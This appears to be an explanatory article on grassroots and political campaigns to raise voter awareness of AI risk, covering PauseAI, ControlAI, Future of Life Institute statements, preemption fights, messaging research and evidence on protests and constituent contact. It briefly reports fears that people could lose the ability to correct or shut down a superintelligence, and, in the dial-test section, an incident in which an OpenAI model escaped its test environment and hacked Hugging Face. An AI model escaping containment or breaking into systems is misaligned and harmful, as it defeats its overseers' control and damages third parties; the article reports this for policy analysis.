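# Grassroots campaigns to raise voter awareness of AI risk: methods, effects on public opinion, and criticisms

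## Why AI risk campaigners turned to voters

Grassroots campaigns on AI risk warn the public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm, and try to turn public awareness into pressure on politicians. They began in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT brought language models to a mass audience, and grew in the United States ahead of the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Smaller campaigns run in Britain and elsewhere. Volunteers protest and write to their representatives, nonprofits collect signatures and buy advertising, and political committees spend money for or against candidates. Companies and investors who want lighter regulation campaign in the same elections.

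### What the campaigners fear

Campaigners' central fear is that people will lose control of advanced AI. Developers might build a superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to make it reliably do what people want. People might then be unable to correct it or switch it off. Campaigners use the term existential risk for the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently and severely disempowers it. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked whether anyone should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also raised more familiar harms, including propaganda and the automation of jobs.

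Misuse is a different worry, because a person with bad intentions could do harm with a capable AI system even if the system never escaped human control. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, listed new bioweapons among the dangers, as Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*.

Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to calculate from, and every estimate is a judgement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), said that the developers themselves see "a significant chance" of human extinction. Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of existing systems, and others criticised the 2023 letter as sensationalist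 and said it drew attention to science fiction at the expense of present problems such as biased algorithms.

### From expert letters to public campaigns

The first appeals went mainly to the industry. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, issued an open letter dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute lists 31,810 signatures. No pause followed, and the companies went on to train larger models. In one line, the signatories anticipated the later campaigns, writing that decisions about whether to develop powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

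Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. The statement contained no probability and no demand, so people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the release, the organisers hoped to make the subject respectable by bringing the risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. Hendrycks already had an audience beyond experts in mind. Vincent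 reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

In the same month, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht. He adopted the existing demand for a pause and opened the campaign to anyone willing to protest or lobby a representative.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute returned with a broader coalition and a stronger demand (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Under the second condition, the ban would stand until the public accepted the technology, even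 if experts agreed it was safe. Early signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

A national poll accompanied the statement. In the launch release, now dated March 2026 on the institute's website, Hardin reported that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the existing unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include people with no firm opinion.

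It is unclear how many people signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures in the period after the launch. The statement's own site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a list on the institute's main site gives 134,015. Both totals are small compared with the American electorate of more than 150 million.

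On 9 February 2026 the institute launched Protect What's Human, a nationwide campaign with a budget in the millions of dollars, to reach that electorate and press for AI safety rules in Congress and in the states. Legislators also took up the demand for a ban. In September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against artificial superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in Congress.

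### Why preemption made elections urgent

Most American regulation of AI has come from the states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Federal preemption, which overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject, could let companies lobby the federal government instead of fifty states. It could also override laws that safety campaigners had won, such as New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for AI developers that the governor signed in December 2025.

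Industry first tried to block state AI laws through Congress, where its allies put a ten-year moratorium on them into a budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports two failed attempts that year. President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He told the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to cut states with such laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal statute overriding conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI.

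The executive order lets the government sue states and withhold money from them, but it does not repeal their laws. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) therefore overstates the order's legal effect in saying that it "neutered" the states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has consistently argued that a president has no power to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that the main attempts to override state laws over the past year had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. Pressure may still work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the suits brought by the Justice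 Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

A lasting override therefore needs Congress, and the midterms decided who would sit in it. Sanders and Schneier argue more convincingly that the order defined the opposing sides in that contest. Industry argues that inconsistent state rules are costly, above all for small firms. The trade group's economist estimated that a single standard would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Opponents reply that the technology moves faster than Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" in objecting to a proposed three-year block on state rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

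The election gave Democrats majorities in both houses, and the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is already changing. As its two sponsors introduced it in July 2026, the bill would have barred states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on developers of the largest models. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a rewrite by its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. A change of majority has many causes, so the rewrite alone is weak evidence that campaigns about AI risk worked.

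### The chain from message to law

A campaign that works through voters depends on five steps, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Voters must see the message, believe it, consider the issue important and put pressure on politicians, who must then change policy.

Exposure means that a voter sees or hears the message in an advertisement, a news story or a conversation. Large budgets do not ensure that voters hear about AI risk. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that a watchdog group had catalogued more than 175 advertisements from AI-funded political committees by August 2026, and that most of them did not discuss AI as an issue.

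Belief requires people to find the danger credible when they hear of it and to still find it credible some weeks later. Salience is the weight a voter gives an issue when choosing a candidate. Someone can want strict AI laws but still vote based on grocery prices. Sanders and Schneier cite a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy, but judge that arguments about human dignity and authenticity had "limited political salience". Brad Carson, a former congressman who founded the pro-regulation network Public First, told NOTUS that his side had $50 million and 85% of public sentiment, while its opponents had $100 million and 15%, and that his side would probably win. His comparison assumes that sentiment turns into votes, which is doubtful.

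A campaign could move far more votes by getting people who already worry about AI to vote on that concern than by persuading others to worry. Suppose, hypothetically, that a campaign reaches 60,000 voters in a congressional district, half of whom already worry about AI. If its message convinces 10% of the other 30,000, and one in twenty of those 3,000 people switches candidates over the issue, persuasion moves 150 votes. If the same message leads one in twenty of the 30,000 who were already worried to switch, it moves 1,500.

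Voters can influence AI policy through elections only if candidates differ on AI and voters know it. Letters, calls and meetings with one's own representative can work between elections and with far fewer people, provided the representative believes that those people speak for others. For policy to change, politicians must also conclude that AI motivated the voters or constituents, and they must find enough colleagues to pass a law, which must then survive court challenges and federal preemption. Opponents of preemption won the Senate vote 99 to 1, but five months later they were fighting the executive order.

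A committee may also change AI policy without changing what voters think about AI, by electing a friendly candidate with advertisements about another subject. Carson said he aimed partly to show candidates that they need not fear the "Death Star" will destroy them if they address AI. A law passed after a campaign may therefore result more from what politicians feared or hoped for from donors than from a change in public opinion.

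### Who campaigns, and under what rules

Three kinds of group campaign on AI. Groups such as PauseAI rely on volunteers. Professionally staffed nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute, which has more than 35 full-time employees, write statements, commission polls and buy advertising. Other groups spend money on elections. Public First Action and its allied committees support candidates who favour regulation, while Leading the Future supports candidates friendly to the industry. Leading the Future's main funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

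American law sorts organisations differently, by what they may do and what they must disclose. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024) explains that a 501(c)(3) charity may teach the public about a risk and do limited lobbying, but may not campaign for or against candidates. A 501(c)(4) issue-advocacy nonprofit may lobby without limit, and may campaign if that is not its primary activity. How to measure "primary" is unsettled, and the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* reports that critics have faulted the tax authority for giving no guidance. These nonprofits report their large donors to the tax authority, but the names are generally not public.

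A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may not give to candidates or parties or coordinate its spending with them, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* confirms that corporations may donate. Incorporated nonprofits can donate too, and the filing may then name the nonprofit but not the people who provided the money.

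Both sides pair super PACs with nonprofits. The organisers of the super PAC Leading the Future added a nonprofit, Build American AI, to run advertisements about legislation. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) notes that the nonprofit need not name its donors. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with aligned super PACs, need not name its donors either. The public learned of its $20 million gift from the AI company Anthropic because Anthropic reported it, as the Texas Tribune (2026) noted. Jenkins writes that Anthropic had given $40 million by August 2026, compared with the $80 million total the group had announced in June.

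The word "grassroots" fits volunteer groups fairly well, because their members do the work. Its use for staffed nonprofits and election spenders is contested. Paid staff may draft a statement that tens of thousands of people sincerely sign, and an organisation with one very large corporate donor may still press for what most voters want. Such groups can be accused of astroturfing, which means presenting a sponsor's campaign as a spontaneous citizens' movement while hiding the sponsor's role.

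## Local chapters, protests and constituent pressure

Volunteers can show a legislator that people in her own district care about AI, which is hard to do with advertising. PauseAI's leaders saw the need for this in February 2026, at a conference they held in the European Parliament. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with them but said she needed more public support before she could act. A better briefing would not have helped, because she already accepted the argument and needed voters who would notice what she did about it.

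PauseAI began in the Netherlands and is now a federation of more than 15 national groups. It says it has run on less than $600,000 since 2023. It wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. Humans in Control is a newer American group that recruits across party lines. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as director in August. ControlAI, a nonprofit whose campaign began in Britain, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. It relies much more on paid staff, who brief politicians directly, and it gives the public tools to add pressure.

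### From recruit to public pledge

Recruitment often starts among people who already worry about AI. PauseAI advises founders of national groups to look for members in AI safety groups and in effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. It also advises them to hold a launch event and invite speakers, journalists and possible volunteers. By PauseAI's count, about two hundred people a month apply to join. Recruiting among people who are already worried finds committed members quickly, but they aren't typical voters. Humans in Control particularly wants students, parents and people from smaller cities and rural areas, and talks to them about jobs, child safety and surveillance as well as loss of control.

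Someone then has to start a local chapter for recruits to join. In Germany, a PauseAI volunteer who works full time on local groups plans each new group's first event with people in the city, travels there and helps them hand out flyers. The group then joins a monthly call with the others, and the national chapter tries to keep it going if its leader leaves. Some early groups collapsed when one or two people got busy or moved away. Humans in Control uses what organisers call a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. The organisation can therefore add teams faster than it hires staff, as long as the volunteers stay.

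Training ranges from an evening call to a conference. PauseAI brought some eighty people from fifteen countries to Brussels to learn organising. In 2025 PauseAI US advertised for group leaders who knew something about AI governance and could give five to ten hours a week, which is a large commitment for someone with a job and children.

Alon Torres has assembled printouts for volunteers meeting legislators, with material from ControlAI and PauseAI. They include a one-page sheet for the volunteer's own use that outlines a 30-minute meeting, suggests replies to common objections and states the request to make.

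Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, has tested what makes a constituent's message credible. *Seeking Policy Impact* (Bergan, 2023) describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues asked elected local officials across the United States to judge an imaginary constituent who had emailed about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the writer rated them as less informed, less sincere and less representative of the community, and were more likely to suspect a form letter. Officials gave the writer more credit for understanding the issue when the email summarised and cited a study. Claiming to have "read a lot" about it helped less. Because the officials only rated the writer, the experiment doesn't show whether citing evidence changes anyone's position.

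Constituents can contact their representatives by sending a one-minute email or meeting them in their office. PauseAI's online tool, Activoice, lets supporters send a personalised email to politicians the national chapter has selected. A similar tool from ControlAI lets British users ask their MP for a law against developing superintelligence. Humans in Control plans to send volunteers to campaign events in the states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, to ask candidates what they would do about AI. It chose the primaries because candidates are still working out their positions at that stage.

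*Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the cost-effectiveness of messaging campaigns, cites a survey in which senior congressional staff said that personal visits count for more than individual messages, and individual messages for more than form letters. The essay notes that staff have an obvious reason to say they listen to constituents. Their ranking is easier to believe than their general claim to be listening.

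A friendly reply from a lawmaker's office is not a commitment, so campaigners have to record what the office said and follow up. PauseAI started doing this late. In mid-2026 it was still setting up a database of contacts and responses, and before its first Activoice campaign it could not count how many people took part.

The campaign finally asks the legislator for a public commitment that would be awkward to take back. PauseAI's French chapter collected pledges from candidates in municipal elections. ControlAI asks British parliamentarians to sign a short *Campaign Statement*, which asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It also refers to the 2023 statement on extinction. The statement asks the country to keep a promise rather than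 adopt the prohibition that ControlAI itself wants, which makes it easier for a cautious backbencher to sign.

### What the groups did, and what changed

PauseAI's record consists mostly of campaign activity. Twelve chapters joined its first coordinated campaign, timed for the AI summit in India, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. The German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Some policymakers have also taken public positions. Sixty signed the British chapter's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. After the Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through the parliament, suggested extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI so that it could restrict development beyond certain levels of capability. PauseAI credits the conference for his suggestion.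 The group does not claim to have changed a law. In mid-2026 it warned that it would run out of money in October.

Humans in Control is too young to judge. It has formed volunteer teams, given presentations in several states and called a day of local events for 14 November 2026. It says the important test is whether volunteers stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that can run without close help from staff. It is also unusually open about how it might fail. It says in-person organising may grow too slowly for 2028, the group may not win trust across party lines, volunteers may push for policies that do nothing about the risks it was founded to reduce, and politics or the technology may change unexpectedly. It adds that even a strong movement would need diplomats and technical experts to produce an international agreement.

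It also worries that people may care about present harms without wanting to organise around loss of control. This may be the hardest problem on its list, because it recruits partly through present harms, and someone who joins over a data centre may reasonably want to campaign about data centres. ControlAI avoids this difficulty by keeping to one subject. In describing its American work, it says it does not support moratoriums on data centres, because they do not address extinction risk.

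ControlAI publishes the most detailed numbers. In its impact report, ControlAI (2026) counts more than 160,000 messages from more than 30,000 people to British and American lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026, or about five messages a person. An American who writes to both senators and a representative sends three messages, so the message total makes the public response look larger than it was. ControlAI's American page now lists 195,000 messages and more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, but neither number measures how many members changed their position.

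In Britain, ControlAI can also count the positions lawmakers have taken. Its advisers began in late 2024 by writing to parliamentarians they did not know. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, one adviser, García Martínez, reports briefing more than 70 by mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

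*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza) reports that the campaign had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Ninety-three of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so roughly 46 of the 650 MPs had signed. The assessment is friendly to ControlAI. Its authors declare a conflict of interest, since they belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) also puts the number of supporters at more than 125 at the end of July.

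About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI says that many of them had never heard of the risk before, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much the briefing persuaded them. Politicians who accept an unsolicited invitation to discuss human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore it, so the remaining MPs may be less likely to sign.

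Constituents seem to have played a small part. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza attributes only about 5 to 10 signatures to them, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The estimate may miss indirect help, such as when an MP agreed to a meeting because several voters had written. Even so, the British results are mainly evidence that paid staff can recruit politicians by briefing them, and much weaker evidence of what grassroots pressure can do.

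Two debates in the House of Lords followed. In March 2026 ControlAI helped the MP Alex Sobel, who later introduced the bill against superintelligence, to table an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported in December 2025 that the government had already said existing rules were sufficient. The campaign had still not secured the policy it wanted by July, when Luciana Berger, the peer who leads it, told Ahmed that success would include formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place".

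In the Big Ask, a British climate campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion. The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. lgonza notes that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians faster than most of the eight campaigns in the comparison, with fewer staff. The Big Ask, however, had more than 100 allied organisations and addressed a problem that most people already recognised, so the letters may not have been the only reason the law passed.

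### Experiments on contacting legislators

Legislators hear most from constituents about popular causes, which they might have supported anyway. To measure the effect of the contact itself, researchers have to choose at random which legislators receive it. Bergan has done this twice, both times with a real campaign.

Bergan published the first experiment, *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, in 2009. Supporters of a New Hampshire coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators. He estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that each legislator in the contacted group received only about three emails on average, which it describes as shockingly low until one considers that a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. In a district that small, three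 emails on one bill may well be more than usual.

The second experiment, *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015), used telephone calls in Michigan, where a health alliance was campaigning in 2011 for a law requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. The researchers grouped legislators by party, chamber, past votes and similar traits so that the comparison groups would be alike. They then randomly assigned each legislator to receive no calls, or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm telephoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator free of charge. It asked those who accepted to give their name and urge support for the bill, then put them straight through.

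Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill on final passage. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that receiving more calls did not increase the effect. Bergan suggests that a handful may be enough when legislators rarely hear from anybody, but the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference between 22 calls and 65. The effect did not clearly vary with the legislator's party or with how competitive the district was.

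The callers in Bergan and Cole's study were real constituents, but a firm had recruited them moments earlier and told them what to say, so the study tested something closer to paid mobilisation than to the work of a volunteer chapter. Chapter members might do better because they know the subject and can contact the office again, or worse if the office comes to recognise the same few names.

The findings apply best to state bills on AI that attract little attention. A campaign can name a specific bill and vote, the parties may not have firm positions yet, and a few informed constituents could stand out. A PauseAI chapter with twenty active members could probably run a campaign the size of the one in New Hampshire.

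Congress differs from the New Hampshire legislature. Members of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, and each U.S. House member represents more than 200 times as many people as a New Hampshire legislator. Bergan expected smaller effects on more prominent and more polarised issues, and AI has been moving in that direction since super PACs took sides on it.

*Writing Your Representatives* tries to quantify the difference. Its model starts from more cautious versions of Bergan's results, estimates how often a small shift in votes would reverse an outcome, and then scales up for population and the greater attention Congress receives. The median estimate is that changing one outcome takes 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The author's 90% range for Congress runs from 810,000 to 17 million, which is appropriately wide given that the evidence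 comes from only two experiments. ControlAI's 195,000 messages did not all go to Congress about the same bill. If they had, the model implies they would have had roughly a one in ten chance of changing a vote there.

What constituents ask for also matters. In Michigan, callers asked for a yes vote on a specific bill. But many messages about AI ask a representative to take extinction risk seriously, or to support a worldwide prohibition that no single legislature can enact. A legislator can agree with such a request and do nothing, and the experiments provide no evidence that this agreement leads to votes later.

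They also don't cover briefings by professional advocates, which won most of ControlAI's signatures. The experimental evidence on such briefings is discouraging. In four field experiments in two US state legislatures, lobbyists explained pending bills to randomly chosen legislators, who were not detectably more likely to co-sponsor the bills or support them on social media. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that the lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice, which is a weakness because lobbying is supposed to work through long relationships. But many of ControlAI's signatories also signed after one conversation. They may have been easier to win over, or signing a statement may be easier than co-sponsoring a bill.

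### Protest and the weather

PauseAI protests partly to show politicians how many people care about AI risk. It has held protests since its first month, when members gathered outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In May 2024 it protested in thirteen countries before the AI summit in Seoul. In February 2026 about 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI organised the march with groups concerned about present-day harms, and a few months later called it the largest AI safety protest so far. The BBC and *MIT Technology Review* covered the march.

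It is hard to tell whether marches change votes, because large protests tend to happen in places that already agree with them. Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott addressed this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). They studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept some people at home, so the researchers compared places that had been about equally likely to have rain on that date, only some of which did. In effect, the weather made rallies bigger in some places at random.

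In places where it stayed dry, the movement was stronger afterwards, more people supported its positions, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterms. Members of Congress from those places also voted more conservatively. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote, so the rallies must have influenced people who had not attended. This argument assumes that rain affected the election only through the rallies. That cannot be proved, but it is hard to see how else one wet afternoon could change votes a year and a half later.

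This is partly encouraging for groups like PauseAI, because some of the effect seems to have come from people organising after they went home from the rally, which is what chapters exist to help them do. But the Tea Party brought out hundreds of thousands of people in hundreds of places on the same day, compared with three hundred in London, and it had a major party ready to receive their votes. PauseAI and Humans in Control avoid siding with a party, for good reasons, so a bystander impressed by a march about AI may have no obvious candidate to vote for.

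### Blockades and the radical flank

Stop AI, a group formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can do. Its members have gone beyond marching by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. The case against them drew publicity in November 2025, when the San Francisco public defender's office had a subpoena delivered to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while he was on stage at a public event.

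Soon afterwards the group expelled one of its founders, Sam Kirchner. A leader of Stop AI said Kirchner had punched him in a dispute about the organisation. Kirchner disappeared within days of his expulsion. Members of Stop AI feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack took place, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

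Other campaigners have to consider how such events affect them. Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's most extreme groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones. A blockade may make people who write letters look reasonable by comparison, or it may persuade the public that everyone who worries about AI is dangerous. PauseAI's leaders seem to expect some of both. They think a successful movement needs radical activists, among other groups, to widen the range of acceptable opinion. But they refuse to work with anyone they expect to encourage violence, and think that being associated with violence could be catastrophic for them unless they disowned it quickly.

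There is fairly good evidence that a radical flank can help a movement's moderates. Herbert Haines showed in 1984 that donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose in the 1960s as more militant groups became prominent, although donors may have had other reasons to give. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments on animal rights and climate change involving 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics, which made the moderates look less extreme by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

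Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Because awareness was not randomly assigned, the link could have another cause.

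Some of the opposing evidence comes from two of the same researchers. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found in a series of experiments that extreme protest reduced support for the movement that engaged in it. Both this and the later result can be true if people turn against the blockaders while warming to their moderate allies. The loss of support becomes a problem when the public sees the two groups as one movement.

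Actual violence appears to be worse for a cause. Omar Wasow, in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972, using rainfall as Madestam and colleagues did. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the presidential election. Nonviolent protests had the opposite effect, raising the Democratic vote in nearby counties by about 2%.

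Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of protests about AI. The contrast helps moderates only if the public knows they exist, and many more Britons in 2022 could have named Friends of the Earth than Americans today could name PauseAI or Humans in Control. Someone who first hears of the movement because an office in San Francisco was locked down may know of no milder group to compare it with.

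## Messages, advertising, books and video

Most voters will never meet a PauseAI volunteer or see a march. If they hear about AI risk at all, it will probably be through an advertisement, a widely debated book or a video that YouTube recommends. Whoever pays for these has to choose a message, an audience, a messenger and a channel. Campaigners disagree most about the message, because warnings about human extinction, the danger that worries many of them most, have done badly when they tested them on the public.

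### Choosing what to say, and to whom

Campaigns usually start with a poll, but polls on AI do little to distinguish strong messages from weak ones, because large majorities agree with almost any sensible principle. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026), 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI" and 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. An advertiser can't tell from those numbers which idea would persuade someone to sign a petition.

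Stronger wording divides people more. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, asked US voters about statements by prominent people with firm views on AI. An attack on AI as a threat to "the working man, his liberty and his worth" was one of the two statements with the highest net agreement. Voters split on the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

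In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They work for the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists focused on AI safety. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and for each one saw four random messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by contacting a representative. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores about zero.

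Jobs scored highest, and the messages about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

These scores are relative. Someone who finds all four messages alarming still has to put one of them last, so a low score does not prove that a message leaves people unmoved. Three messages also cover only a little of what could be said about a theme. A single line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and one clumsy line about extinction could have done the same for existential risk.

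The jobs theme also has a weakness, because people in focus groups cared deeply about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang found something similar when they gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

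In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see where their response drops. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

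Before the second round, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks they had thought speculative now seemed real to them. Engagious therefore recommends starting with present harms such as job losses, then describing the incident, raising the risk of catastrophe, and ending with specific rules.

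The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect", but it gives no scores or number of participants and does not say who paid for the work. Between rounds, it also added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction and dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users did not think it applied to them. Some of the improvement may have come from these changes.

In an online experiment by Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa, negative messages about AI and the environment raised support for regulation. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them, although campaigners tend to assume that a distinguished messenger helps. A bereaved parent or a senator from the viewer's own party might make more difference, because the viewer would have a different reason to listen.

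Trippenbach and colleagues used a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries to choose an audience. Respondents read fifteen pairs of opposing statements and marked where their own view fell between the two. A statistical model then sorted people with similar answers into twenty groups. The researchers recommend concentrating on two groups that are worried about AI and inclined to take civic action. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI eagerly but fear for their own white-collar jobs. "World Guardians" are a little older and more affluent, sign petitions and worry more about future generations than about themselves. Because both groups are already worried, a campaign only has to persuade them to act.

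### Protect What's Human

The Future of Life Institute launched its campaign Protect What's Human in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, puts the budget at up to $8 million, with an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each state. He writes that several of the states were considering AI laws. All five also had a US Senate seat on the ballot in November, though he does not give this as a reason for choosing them. According to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026), the institute was spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina, about 11 cents per resident.

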